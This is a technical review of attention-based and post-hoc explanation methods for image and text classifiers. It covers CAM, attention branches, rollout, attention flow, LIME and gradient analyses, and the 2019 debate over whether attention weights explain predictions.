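An ordinary VGG network condenses a photograph into one global vector, which its last layers classify. Jetley and colleagues closed this route. Their network computes an attention weight for each location at a chosen layer and classifies the image from the weighted average alone:

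$$c_i=\langle u,\ \ell_i+g\rangle,\qquad a_i=\frac{e^{c_i}}{\sum_j e^{c_j}},\qquad g_a=\sum_i a_i\ell_i$$

In these formulas, $\ell_i$ is the feature vector at location $i$, $g$ is the global vector, $u$ is a learned vector and the angle brackets denote a dot product. The vector $g_a$ replaces $g$ in the final classification. With attention at two or three layers, the network joins the resulting vectors end to end and classifies them together.

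Besides adding an attention module to VGG, Jetley and colleagues placed two more convolutional layers at the end of the network and moved the first two pooling steps, which shrink the feature maps, to after these layers. The layers that supply the attention maps (the 7th, 10th and 13th) therefore work on finer grids than before. The researchers trained the networks from scratch on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, with 300 passes through the data.

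The global vector $g$ does not affect the attention weights in this network. The diagram shows it as a query, which suggests that each location is weighted by how well it fits the image as a whole. But in the formula above, the term $\langle u,g\rangle$ adds the same amount to every location's score, and the softmax cancels any amount that all scores share. The layers that serve only to compute $g$ therefore have no influence on the prediction. When Jetley and colleagues took the global vector from a different photograph, the map hardly changed. They attributed this to the small size of the global features, but the formula alone is enough to explain it. Their alternative score, $\langle\ell_i,g\rangle$, does depend on the global vector, and taking that vector from a photograph of a similar object shifted attention towards that object. A designer's account of what an attention module does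 may thus be wrong even when the module works well.

VGG's error on CIFAR-100 fell from 30.6% to 23.2% with attention at two layers. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of attention, because the later pooling also changed the features. *Reproduction Report on "Learn to Pay Attention"* (2018) replicated the classification results on three datasets, including CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Adding the same attention mechanism to a 164-layer ResNet slightly increased its error. Jetley and colleagues suggest that ResNet's skip connections, which carry features from earlier layers past later ones, may already do a similar job.

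### CAM and the cost of replacing the last layers

Class activation mapping, or CAM, is the simplest case of changing a model in order to explain it. It has no attention module and only requires a network to end in a particular way. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, used networks that sum each of the last feature maps over all positions (in effect averaging it) and feed the results to a single linear layer. Because the order of these two sums doesn't matter, the score for class $c$ is also the total of a map $M^c$:

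$$M^c_{ij}=\sum_k w_k^c A^k_{ij},\qquad S^c=\sum_{i,j}M^c_{ij}$$

As in Grad-CAM's formula, $A^k_{ij}$ is the value of feature map $k$ in row $i$ and column $j$, and $w_k^c$ is the output layer's weight for feature map $k$ and class $c$. The total is exact, so the explanation involves no approximation for this last part of the network, but it doesn't cover how the earlier layers computed the features.

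AlexNet and VGG end in fully connected layers, which mix all positions together, so Zhou and colleagues replaced those layers with a convolutional layer, an averaging step and a new output layer. They then fine-tuned the networks on ImageNet's 1.3 million training images. The top-1 error, the share of images for which the network's first choice of class is wrong, rose from 31.2% to 33.4% for VGG and from 42.6% to 51.1% for AlexNet. Adding two more convolutional layers reduced AlexNet's error to 44.9%. Zhou and colleagues describe the usual drop in performance as 1–2%, which fits their top-5 errors (the share of images for which all five of the network's top choices are wrong) better than their top-1 errors.

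Some of this loss in accuracy came from changes made to sharpen the maps. GoogLeNet already ended in an averaging step, so CAM could explain it without modification, on a grid of 7 by 7 cells. Zhou and colleagues removed several of its layers to get a grid of 14 by 14. This reduced the top-1 localisation error from 60.1% to 56.4% but raised the classification error from 31.9% to 35.0%.

Fukui and colleagues later measured CAM's effect on error again with newer networks. CAM raised the error of a VGG network with batch normalisation by 1.18 percentage points, while the error of a 152-layer ResNet barely changed, falling by 0.08 points. ResNet already ends in an averaging step and a linear layer, so little had to change. CAM is therefore a post-hoc method for networks that already end this way, but all others must be retrained.

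Selvaraju and colleagues introduced Grad-CAM, which removes this restriction by using gradients instead of the output layer's weights. In their comparison, Grad-CAM used the original VGG-16, which had a classification error of 30.4%, while the version modified for CAM had an error of 33.4%. Grad-CAM located objects about as well as CAM, with a top-1 localisation error of 56.5% against 57.2%. On a network where CAM can be used, both methods weight the feature maps in the same proportions.

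### Attention Branch Network

An Attention Branch Network uses an attention map to make its decision, whereas CAM computes a similar map after the network has decided. Fukui and colleagues split an existing classifier at some layer. The first part becomes the feature extractor, and the second becomes the perception branch, which gives the final answer. They add an attention branch between the two, which uses the extracted features to compute one map for each of the $K$ classes.

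The attention branch uses these $K$ maps twice. It averages each one to obtain class probabilities of its own, as CAM does, and it merges all of them into a single map $M$ with values between 0 and 1. That map reweights the extracted features $g_c$, where $c$ now numbers the channels, and the perception branch classifies the result:

$$g'_c=(1+M)\cdot g_c,\qquad L=L_{att}+L_{per}$$

$L_{att}$ is the classification loss of the attention branch, and $L_{per}$ is that of the perception branch. $L_{att}$ trains the $K$ maps to contain evidence for the correct class. Only $L_{per}$ trains the step that merges them into $M$, so the map that users see depends on what helps the perception branch.

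Multiplying the features by $1+M$ leaves them at full strength where $M$ is 0 and doubles them where $M$ is 1, so a dark area of the map can still decide the prediction. Fukui and colleagues also tried multiplying by $M$ alone, which would remove the features wherever the map is 0, but $1+M$ gave lower errors for four of the five ResNets they tested on CIFAR-100. The network merges the maps of all classes, so $M$ isn't specific to any one class. For a photograph of an Australian terrier and a seat belt, it highlighted both. Fukui and colleagues consider this a success, but the map does not show which object contributed to which answer.

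| Design | Base network | Dataset | Top-1 error before | Top-1 error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jetley and colleagues | VGG | CIFAR-10 | 7.8% | 5.2% |
| | VGG | CIFAR-100 | 30.6% | 23.2% |
| | VGG | CUB (bird species) | 34.6% | 26.8% |
| | ResNet-164 | CIFAR-10 | 6.0% | about 6.9% |
| | ResNet-164 | CIFAR-100 | 25.3% | about 26.8% |
| Fukui and colleagues | ResNet-110 | CIFAR-100 | 24.1% | 22.8% |
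| | VGG with batch normalisation | ImageNet | 26.2% | 25.6% |
| | ResNet-152 | ImageNet | 22.2% | 21.4% |

These gains are a good reason to use attention in a new system. But when the error on CIFAR-100 falls from 30.6% to 23.2%, the original network and the one with attention must disagree on at least 7 of every 100 test images. For those images, the attention map explains an answer that the original network did not give.

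### Transformers: trained attention in a frozen model

Reading a trained transformer's attention weights does not change the model. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) describes its methods for summarising those weights as post-hoc.

Attention weights are hard to use as an explanation because there are so many of them. Each layer has several attention heads, which compute separate sets of weights in parallel. ViT-B-16 has 12 layers of 12 heads, so one photograph produces 144 tables of weights, each with a row and a column for each of the 196 patches and for the class token. An explanation map has only 196 numbers, one per patch. Someone has to choose a rule for combining the tables, and the choice can change which patches rank highest.

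The usual ways to combine attention weights across heads are to take the mean or the maximum. Suppose one of 12 heads gives a first patch a weight of 0.9 and the others give it 0, while all 12 give a second patch 0.1. The mean ranks the second patch higher (0.1 to 0.075), and the maximum ranks the first higher (0.9 to 0.1). Taking the mean can therefore hide a high weight from a specialised head, while taking the maximum discards how many heads agree. Both also leave out the values, so they lose the direction of each contribution. In an example from Lopardo and colleagues, the mean and the maximum both ranked "popular" as the most important word in a review, while LIME and the gradient methods did not.

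For the layers, the simplest choice is to read only the last one, but by then each position holds a mixture of many tokens. Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema introduced, traces the weights back to the input. It averages the heads in each layer and then mixes the resulting table $A^{(l)}$ half and half with the identity matrix $I$. The identity matrix stands for the skip connection that carries each token's features past the attention step. Rollout then multiplies the tables of all $L$ layers:

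$$R=\tilde A^{(L)}\cdots\tilde A^{(2)}\tilde A^{(1)},\qquad \tilde A^{(l)}=\tfrac12 A^{(l)}+\tfrac12 I$$

Suppose a model has two layers, a class token and two patches. In the second layer, the class token gives 0.8 of its attention to position 1 and 0.2 to position 2. In the first layer, position 1 gives 0.8 of its attention to patch 2 and 0.2 to itself, while the other positions attend only to themselves. Based on the last layer alone, patch 1 appears to matter four times as much as patch 2. Rollout averages each layer's attention matrix with the identity matrix to account for residual connections, then multiplies the results across layers. This gives patch 1 a score of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 and patch 2 a score of 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.26. Patch 2 scores higher because position 1 gave it most of its attention in the first layer.

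The half-and-half mixture is a convention, however. If the skip connection were weighted 0.8 instead of 0.5, patch 1 would again rank first, at 0.13 against 0.07. Rola (2026), in *An equality condition for the Dobrushin bound on attention rollout*, notes that DINOv2, a family of vision transformers, learns its own scaling for each branch, so its true proportion is not one half.

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a small six-layer transformer that predicts whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They replaced one word at a time with an "unknown" marker and measured the change in the model's output. The final layer's raw attention had a rank correlation of 0.29 with these changes, while rollout had 0.71. The correlation with gradients improved less, from 0.46 to 0.54, and for DistilBERT, a larger pretrained model, the correlation rose only from 0.09 to 0.13. A second method,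 attention flow, treats the weights as the capacities of pipes and computes how much could flow from each input token. It did about as well as rollout or slightly better, but the computation it needs in the worst case grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens.

According to Rola, rollout covers only the mixing of tokens and leaves out the value and output projections, the feed-forward layers and the normalisation. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, add that it produces the same map for every class and cannot separate evidence for a class from evidence against it. Their alternative replaces each attention weight with the product of the weight's gradient for the chosen class and a relevance score passed back from the output. It keeps only the positive products and averages them over the heads. The resulting map depends on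 the class, but the method requires a backward pass and loses the negative contributions.

Rollout is nevertheless still used regularly. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of explanation methods, names rollout and relevance propagation as the two standard methods for transformers. *Seeing Before Colliding* (2026) applies rollout to a frozen image encoder in a driving simulation, but only as a visual sanity check. Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, describe rollout as reading the components that route information in the model, but concede that the model never computes the product. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) makes a similar objection for language models, noting that attention-based scores take little compute but do not directly measure how an input token affects the output.

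Recent variants mostly change what goes into the product. *There is More to Attention* (2025) filters each head before combining them, keeping only weights that stand out from that head's average, so that heads with flat attention do not obscure the others. *Token-Oriented Semantic Communication with Pretrained Vision Transformers* (2026) uses attention to decide which image patches a device should send to a server for classification. It found that the last layers' attention shifts towards the background, while full rollout includes noise from the early layers. Rollout over a selected range of layers estimated the relevant patches better than either and, using only a forward pass, matched or beat gradient-weighted attention over the main operating range.

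Some DINOv2 models have four special "register" tokens, which don't correspond to any part of the image. Rola found that the largest difference between any two tokens' weights in DINOv2's averaged attention often involved a single register, and that this difference shrank markedly without that token. Anyone drawing a map also has to decide whether to remove special tokens before multiplying the tables or only at the end, because the choice can change the result.

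In language models that generate text, each token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it, so early tokens accumulate weight simply because more positions can reach them. Abnar and Zuidema, who had tested only models without this restriction, advised correcting for it before using rollout or flow. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) adds that softmax attention spreads out as texts grow longer than those seen in training, so it may be hard for rollout to single out any token in a deep model with a long input.

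## What can be proved about attention and post-hoc scores in one model

When two explanations of the same frozen model disagree, different weights cannot be the reason. Lopardo and colleagues took a classifier simple enough to express such disagreements as formulas. It extends their one-layer text classifier to $K$ attention heads. Each head has its own keys, values and query, and its own part of the output layer, $W_\ell$, which turns the head's weighted average into a single number. The output is the average of these numbers:

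$$f=\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}W_\ell^{(i)}\sum_{t=1}^{T_{\max}}\alpha_t^{(i)}v_t^{(i)}$$

The model classifies a film review as positive if $f$ is above zero. Its input holds up to $T_{\max}=256$ tokens, and padding fills any unused positions and also receives attention. With a single head, $f$ is the sum of $\alpha_t c_t$, where $c_t=W_\ell v_t$ is what token $t$ contributes per unit of attention. An attention map shows $\alpha_t$ but not $c_t$.

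### What the gradient adds

The network multiplies each token's embedding $e_t$, its list of numbers at the input, by the matrices $W_v$ and $W_k$ to get the value and the key. Lopardo and colleagues derived the gradient of the output with respect to this embedding. With one head, it comes to

$$\nabla_{e_t}f=\alpha_t\left[W_v^\top W_\ell^\top+\frac{c_t-f}{\sqrt d}\,W_k^\top q\right]$$

where $q$ is again the query and $d$ the length of the key vectors. With several heads, the gradient is the average of the heads' separate gradients. The formula is exact. It has two terms because an embedding affects the output through the value and through the key. The term with $W_v$ covers the value: if it changes, the output changes in proportion to the token's attention. The term with $W_k$ covers the key: if the token matches the query better, it takes attention from all the others, which raises the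 output only if its value contributes more than the average value does.

For a token with an average value, the key term disappears. With one head, the gradient is then $\alpha_t$ times a vector that is the same for every token, so attention and gradient size rank such tokens in the same order. Lopardo and colleagues think this partly explains why attention correlates with some gradient scores, though they warn that it may not hold in deeper models. The shared vector can have negative entries, so a token with high attention can get a negative score.

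A gradient is a list of numbers, and there are several ways to reduce it to one score per token. Taking its length loses the sign. Multiplying it by the embedding, a method called gradient × input, keeps the sign. For one head, the result simplifies to

$$e_t^\top\nabla_{e_t}f=\alpha_tc_t+\alpha_ts_t\,(c_t-f)$$

where $s_t$ is the token's score before the softmax.

### LIME in the limit

When LIME alters a text, it replaces random words with an "unknown" token. Lopardo and colleagues worked out what its coefficients approach as the number of altered texts grows. For word $j$ and a single head, their result is

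$$\beta_j\approx\frac32\sum_{t:\,\xi_t=j}\left(\alpha_tc_t-\alpha_{h,t}c_{h,t}\right)$$

With several heads, the coefficient is the average over the heads. The sum covers every position $t$ whose token $\xi_t$ is the word $j$. The index $h$ marks the unknown token. Its contribution per unit of attention at position $t$ is $c_{h,t}$, and $\alpha_{h,t}$ is the attention it would receive there if unknown tokens filled the whole text. The coefficient depends on the difference between what a word adds to the output and what its replacement would add. If the output layer turns a word's value into zero, the word's own term is zero, however much attention the word receives. A word scores close to zero if it adds about as much as the unknown token would, so the choice of replacement affects every score.

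The theorem assumes that no word repeats, that values and scores have fixed bounds, and that the text has $T=T_{\max}^{\varepsilon}$ tokens, with $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1. The proof gives errors of order $T_{\max}^{-3/2}$ and $T_{\max}^{\varepsilon-2}$, so the printed error term, of order $T_{\max}^{(2-\varepsilon)\vee 3/2}$, evidently has the wrong exponent. The symbol $\vee$ means the larger of the two numbers, so the printed error would grow with the window and make the approximation worthless.

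Even these errors are not small relative to the coefficients, which are only of order $1/T_{\max}$ because the model spreads its attention over the whole window. As fractions of a coefficient, the errors are of order $1/\sqrt{T_{\max}}$ and $T/T_{\max}$. For the 99-token review that Lopardo and colleagues use as an example, these fractions are about 0.06 and 0.39, each multiplied by an unknown constant.

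A simple case suggests that the proof's error bound is too small. If all tokens, including the unknown one, have the same value, the output is the same for every text, and LIME gives every word a coefficient of zero. But the formula gives each word a coefficient proportional to $\alpha_t-\alpha_{h,t}$, which can be as large as the coefficients it is meant to approximate. The formula leaves out the attention that a word takes from the others, which the gradient formula includes. Replacing one word changes each other token's contribution only slightly, but the proof omits these changes without estimating their sum over the whole window.

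The factor of 3/2 is doubtful too. If all tokens receive equal attention, the output is a linear function of which words are present, and LIME recovers the difference $\alpha_tc_t-\alpha_{h,t}c_{h,t}$ without the 3/2. The extra half seems to come from a step that treats the number of removed words as independent of whether word $j$ survived, although a word is more likely to survive when LIME removes few words. The factor is the same for every word, so it doesn't affect the ranking.

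Lopardo and colleagues also compared the formula with LIME's official software. The average distance between the two lists of coefficients was 0.808 over the test reviews (standard deviation 0.219). They consider the match very good, but the figure is hard to judge without knowing the typical size of the coefficients. The theorem is best read as a rough description of what LIME's scores depend on. Like the gradient, these scores depend on the values and the output layer, and they can be negative.

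### Removing a word in two ways

Suppose a one-head classifier processes the review "nice but slow". It gives most of its attention to "but", although the output layer maps that word's value to zero.

| Word | Attention | Contribution per unit of attention | Output if a neutral token replaces the word | Output if the word is deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| but | 0.6 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| nice | 0.3 | 2 | −0.30 | −0.43 |
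| slow | 0.1 | −3 | 0.60 | 0.67 |

The output for the full review is 0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 2 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.3, a weak "positive". An attention map ranks "but" highest, although its direct contribution is zero. Replacing "but" with a token that receives the same attention and also contributes zero leaves the output at 0.3, so "but" has no importance by this test.

Deleting "but" gives a different answer. The softmax then divides the attention between the two remaining words, 0.75 to "nice" and 0.25 to "slow", and the output rises to 0.75. By this test, "but" lowered the output by 0.45, more than the 0.37 for "slow". Gradient × input also gives "but" a negative score. If the scores before the softmax are 1.79, 1.10 and 0, which produce the attention weights in the table, "but" gets −0.32, "nice" 1.16 and "slow" −0.30.

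All these numbers correctly describe the same frozen model, but they differ because they measure different things. A claim that a word is important is therefore incomplete unless it specifies what replaces the word. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, describe methods that set a word's embedding to zero and others that leave the word out. LIME can instead replace the word with an unknown token, which has its own attention weight and value.

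### Different attention, same output

If the classifier had given "but" 0.1 of its attention, "nice" 0.6 and "slow" 0.3, the output would also have been 0.3, even though "but" would have gone from the most attention to the least. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) proved in *On Identifiability in Transformers* that such alternative weights generally exist when a text is long enough. They call the attention weights not identifiable, meaning that the head's output does not determine them.

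The proof starts from the fact that a head's output is a weighted sum of one vector per token. If these vectors have 64 entries, as in BERT, at most 64 of them can be linearly independent. In a text of more than 64 tokens, some combinations of the vectors therefore sum to zero, and adding the coefficients of such a combination to the weights leaves the output unchanged. The new weights must still add up to 1, which removes one degree of freedom. They must also stay positive, which they do if the change is small enough, because softmax weights are always above zero. For a text of 512 tokens, this leaves at least 447 independent directions in which the weights could change without affecting the output.

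Brunner and colleagues propose "effective attention", which removes the part of the attention weights that cannot affect the output. In BERT, it matches raw attention for texts of up to 64 tokens and diverges from it as texts get longer. BERT's middle layers appear to give a lot of attention to the separator token that marks the end of a sentence. This attention to the separator disappears in effective attention, so it did not affect what those layers computed.

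Effective attention can be negative, and it doesn't measure contributions either. For "nice but slow", it is 0 for "but", 0.046 for "nice" and −0.069 for "slow", so "slow" gets the score with the larger magnitude although "nice" contributed twice as much. This is an extreme case, because each value is a single number. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes another correction, "efficient attention", which restores identifiability and keeps the weights a probability distribution.

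*More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) objects that Brunner and colleagues ignored how a head produces its weights. Any alternative weights would have to come from keys and queries, and the paper finds that the size of the key vectors strongly affects identifiability. The objection matters for a frozen model because such a model computes only one set of weights for each input, which anyone with access can read. Brunner and colleagues' proof shows that part of those weights may be irrelevant to the output, but not that the model could have produced the alternative weights.

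Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, compare different models that solve the same task, which is to process sequences of brackets that must close in the right order, as in "[()]". They prove that a two-layer transformer can generate such sequences with uniform attention, which gives every earlier token the same weight. The network can represent matching brackets so that they cancel in the average, leaving only the unmatched ones for later layers to decode. Attention therefore doesn't have to point to the last unmatched bracket, though one might expect it to, since a natural method is to keep a stack of open brackets. In their test, models with uniform attention reached more than 99% accuracy.

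Ordinary training did not reliably lead to stack-like attention either. Wen and colleagues trained two-layer models from 40 random starting points on sequences of fewer than 28 brackets. The models predicted closing brackets with at least 97% accuracy, but for one test sequence their attention patterns differed by 2.20 to 2.27 on average, measured as the sum of squared differences, compared with 2.85 for purely random patterns. When the researchers fixed the output of the first layer to contain only each bracket's type and depth, the difference fell to 0.24, so a more constrained design can make attention more consistent. High accuracy is therefore no reason to believe that a model's attention reveals its method, since the values and later layers can perform the computation, though these results don't show that any one model's attention is wrong.

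### Attention flow and Shapley values

Shapley values, which come from game theory, avoid relying on a single removal. Suppose a group of players earns a payoff $u$ together. A player's Shapley value is the average amount by which the payoff rises when the player joins, over all $n!$ orders in which the $n$ players could arrive:

$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_R\left[u(P_i^R\cup\{i\})-u(P_i^R)\right]$$

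Here $P_i^R$ is the set of players who arrive before player $i$ in order $R$. The values add up to the full payoff. A player who never changes the payoff gets zero, two players who always change it by the same amount get the same value, and a player's value in the sum of two games is the sum of their values in each game. No other way of dividing the payoff meets all these conditions.

In explanations, the players are usually tokens and the payoff is the model's output for the tokens present. The Shapley values are unique only once someone has chosen how to handle the absent tokens. For "nice but slow", replacing absent tokens with neutral ones gives values of 0 for "but", 0.6 for "nice" and −0.3 for "slow". Deleting absent tokens instead gives 0.06, 1.65 and −1.40. The value for "but" is then slightly positive, although deleting it from the full review raised the output, because the average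 includes the case where "but" is added to "slow" alone and takes attention away from that strongly negative word.

In *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021) argue that unequal attention weights cannot be Shapley values of any game, but attention flows can. Abnar and Zuidema's attention flow method treats attention weights as pipe capacities. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky show that when the players are tokens in the same layer and the payoff is the total flow through them, each token's outflow is its Shapley value. They compute the flow once for the whole network, so blocking one token reduces the total by exactly that token's outflow.

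The two results use different rules for removing a token. In the argument against attention weights, the attention that the removed token received is redistributed to the remaining tokens, while in the argument for attention flow, nothing is redistributed. Without redistribution, any set of scores counts as Shapley values, because when a group's payoff is the sum of its members' scores, each member's Shapley value is its own score. The raw attention weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 are also Shapley values in this sense. *Attention Flows for General Transformers* (2022), which extends the method to decoders, calls its own version of the correspondence "trivial".

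The guarantees therefore apply to flow, which may not match the prediction. With a single layer, each word's flow to the classification token is its attention weight, so "but" would still rank highest. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky acknowledge that total flow doesn't measure whether a prediction is correct, but say that it reflects the model's confidence. With one layer, total flow can't reflect confidence either, because the weights add up to 1 for every input. They argue for attention flow partly because exact Shapley values for the model's output require testing $2^n$ groups of tokens, and estimates from random orders can be imprecise.

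*Generalized Attention Flow* (2025) points out that several different flows can reach the same maximum, so the scores may depend on which one the algorithm happens to find. The paper adds a term that makes the solution unique and proves that the resulting scores are Shapley values. Uniqueness does not guarantee that the flow is faithful to the model.

*Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) compared attention with Shapley interaction values, which measure what tokens contribute jointly to the output. In a preliminary analysis of selected sentences, raw attention weights correlated only weakly and inconsistently with these values. The gradient of the output with respect to the attention weights correlated more strongly, and across more layers and heads. Lopardo and colleagues' model may explain why. With one head, and with the weights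 treated as independent, this gradient equals $c_t$, the contribution per unit of attention, which an attention map leaves out.

The same kind of disagreement appears in an applied paper, *Ring-based Spatial Transformer* (2026), which predicts pedestrian flow from the buildings in zones around a location. The zone within 100 metres ranked highest by attention, but its features contributed little to the predictions according to SHAP, a popular method for estimating Shapley values. The paper considers SHAP the more reliable measure of contributions. Like the word "but", the zone may have received high attention while having little direct effect, though the disagreement alone does not prove this.

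### Following the whole computation

According to Bastings and Filippova, the implied goal of much attention research is to show a model's developer which input words mattered most to a prediction. They argue that there is no good reason to prefer attention to post-hoc methods for this purpose. Post-hoc methods typically take account of the whole computation, from the word embeddings to the output. Attention weights describe only one point in that computation, where the words' features may already be mixed, and they don't show what later layers do with the result.

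They also reject convenience as a defence of attention. Computing a gradient takes one line of code in common software and one backward pass, in addition to the forward pass that attention also needs. Researchers also often judge attention by how well it agrees with gradient scores, in which case they could use those scores directly.

Lopardo and colleagues' formulas support this argument for a one-layer model, since the gradient and LIME both depend on the values and the output layer. But this doesn't determine which post-hoc method to use, because methods that follow the whole computation can disagree. For "nice but slow", deletion, neutral replacement and gradient × input give "but" scores of −0.45, 0 and −0.32. In slides from January 2025, Lopardo and colleagues concluded that there was "no clear recommended choice" among the methods they had analysed.

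Bastings and Filippova concede that erasing words creates out-of-distribution inputs and that some post-hoc methods have proved unreliable. They also concede that one score per word can explain a prediction only in a narrow sense, because it cannot show how words interact. They consider the role of attention inside a model a legitimate subject of research. Attention may also be useful for other purposes. In one study they mention, attention trained with human guidance helped people finish a task faster.

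The formulas for the gradient and LIME cover a single attention layer, without the skip connections and nonlinear layers of a standard transformer. They do not automatically extend to deeper models. Lopardo and colleagues say skip connections would be easy to add, but approximation errors could build up from layer to layer. Software can still compute exact gradients in a deep network, though without a simple formula that relates them to attention.

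Lopardo and colleagues trained a classifier with six layers of six heads, which reached 82% accuracy on film reviews. For one negative review, the correlation between LIME's coefficients and the average attention in the first layer was −0.42, or 0.67 when the researchers used the coefficients' absolute values. In this review, attention partly reflected how strongly a word counted, but not whether it counted for or against the prediction. One review is not enough to establish how often that happens. In January 2025, the researchers listed a proof for several layers as future work.

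## Experiments that replace or retrain attention weights

In 2019, three pairs of researchers ran experiments on whether attention weights explain a text classifier's predictions. They reached different conclusions, partly because they kept different parts of the network fixed. Two pairs changed the attention weights inside a trained network, and the third trained new networks. Bastings and Filippova point out that the dispute mostly concerned simple classifiers with a single attention mechanism on top of a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text in both directions. The features this network computes at each word, called its hidden state, can therefore carry information from the whole text.

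### Other attention weights in the same network

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, trained networks with attention on 12 English-language tasks, including judging whether film reviews were positive or negative, finding signs of diabetes in hospital discharge summaries and answering questions about news articles. They reasoned that if attention explains a prediction, it should rank words much as other measures of importance do, and changing it should change the output.

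They compared attention with gradients and with leave-one-out scores, which measure how much the output changes when a word is removed. Kendall's τ measures how well two rankings agree, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for the same order. The table gives averages for some datasets, with a range where the classes differ. In the simple network, each word's features come from that word alone.

| Dataset | LSTM: attention and gradients | LSTM: attention and leave-one-out | Simple network: attention and gradients |
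|---|---|---|---|
| SST (film review sentences) | 0.38–0.40 | 0.33–0.34 | 0.69 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| 20 Newsgroups (baseball or hockey) | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Diabetes | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| CNN (questions about news) | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

A τ of 0.37 means that attention and gradients rank about 68% of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50% expected by chance. On most datasets, gradients and leave-one-out scores agreed with each other considerably better than either did with attention. Jain and Wallace suspect that the recurrent layers cause the weaker agreement with attention, because an attention weight applies to a hidden state that may contain information about many words, while the attention map shows that weight on a single word.

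Jain and Wallace held the attention weights fixed when they computed gradients in this test, so the scores leave out any effect a word has by shifting attention towards or away from other words. Leave-one-out scores include that effect and gave similar results. The choice of statistic matters more. Kendall's τ counts every pair of words equally, including the many words that hardly matter. In *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020) used Pearson correlation, which depends more on the few words with large scores. For an ordinary LSTM, they found a correlation between attention and gradients of 0.80 on IMDB but only 0.43 on Amazon reviews. Jain and Wallace acknowledged that irrelevant words add noise, but noted that the same noise should have lowered the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out scores.

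In their second experiment, Jain and Wallace kept the whole trained network, including the hidden states, and replaced only the attention weights. In one negative film review, the original attention was strongest on "waste", and the network gave the review a 0.01 probability of being positive. They found other weights that were strongest on "was" and left the probability at 0.01. Even shuffling the original weights at random changed the output by a median of 0.006.

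To find such weights, they searched for the attention $\tilde\alpha$ that differed most from the original $\hat\alpha$ while keeping the output $\hat y$ almost the same:

$$\max_{\tilde\alpha}\ \mathrm{JSD}(\tilde\alpha,\hat\alpha)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{TVD}\big[\hat y(\tilde\alpha),\hat y(\hat\alpha)\big]\le\epsilon$$

With two classes, the total variation distance (TVD) is the change in the predicted probability. The limit $\epsilon$ was 0.01 for classification and 0.05 for question answering. The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) is 0 for identical attention and 0.693 for attention on entirely different words. If a share $s$ of the attention moves to words that had none and the rest stays in place, the divergence is $0.693s$.

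For many texts, the search came close to the maximum of 0.693. The main exception was the diabetes task. When the network had detected diabetes, moving its attention did change the output, probably because a few words in the summary, such as the name of the disease, revealed the answer.

### Setting attention weights to zero

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) set chosen attention weights in a trained network to zero, scaled up the remaining weights to add up to 1, and ran the final layer on the result. The hidden states stayed the same, so the test shows only whether attention ranks the inputs of the attention layer correctly, which is an easier requirement than ranking the words themselves.

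Their classifiers sorted questions by topic or predicted review ratings, with five or ten classes. Some had one attention layer over all words. Others were hierarchical, with attention first over the words in each sentence and then over the sentences. In the hierarchical recurrent networks, removing the sentence with the highest attention changed the decision for only about 9% to 14% of test documents, although a typical document had fewer than 20 sentences. Several sentences may have contained enough evidence for the same answer. The sentence with the highest attention still usually affected the output more than a randomly chosen one, so attention was not arbitrary.

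Serrano and Smith removed items one at a time, starting with the highest attention weight, until the model's decision changed. With a good ranking, few removals should be enough. They compared this order with a random order and two gradient-based orders. One ranked items by the gradient of the decision with respect to each attention weight, which reflects the item's contribution per unit of attention, and the other by that gradient multiplied by the weight.

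Ranking words by attention often worked better than a random order but usually worse than ranking them by gradients. In every network with an encoder (the layers that mix information between words), the documents where the gradient order changed the decision sooner outnumbered those where the attention order did by at least 1.6 to 1. When a recurrent network attended to all the words, changing its decision often required removing most of them, even though only a few had high weights. A reader who looked only at the words with high weights would have missed much of what supported the decision.

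The encoder seems to explain much of this. Decisions changed sooner when each word's features drew only on its close neighbours, and sooner still when they drew on no other words. In the networks without an encoder, attention was about as good as the gradients or better, but these networks were less accurate. With one attention layer over all words, removing the recurrent encoder lowered accuracy by 3.2 percentage points on Yahoo questions and 6.4 on Amazon reviews.

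### Wiegreffe and Pinter's four tests

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted Jain and Wallace's correlations but objected to the substituted weights. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the layers that produce them and searched for new weights separately for each text. This left the search a great deal of freedom, because an average IMDB review has 179 weights and the output is a single number. Jain and Wallace had not shown that any trained network would produce the weights they found. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a second explanation does not make the first one false.

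They proposed four tests and applied them to the binary classification tasks. The scores below are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and combine the share of predicted positives that are correct with the share of actual positives that the model finds.

The first test is whether a task needs attention at all. Wiegreffe and Pinter retrained the LSTM with uniform attention. F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes task and from 0.938 to 0.899 on a task about types of anaemia. It fell less on IMDB (0.902 to 0.879) and SST (0.831 to 0.822), and barely changed on AG News (0.964 to 0.960). If a network does as well without learned attention, showing that other weights give the same output is weak evidence about attention in general. They dropped both news datasets for this reason.

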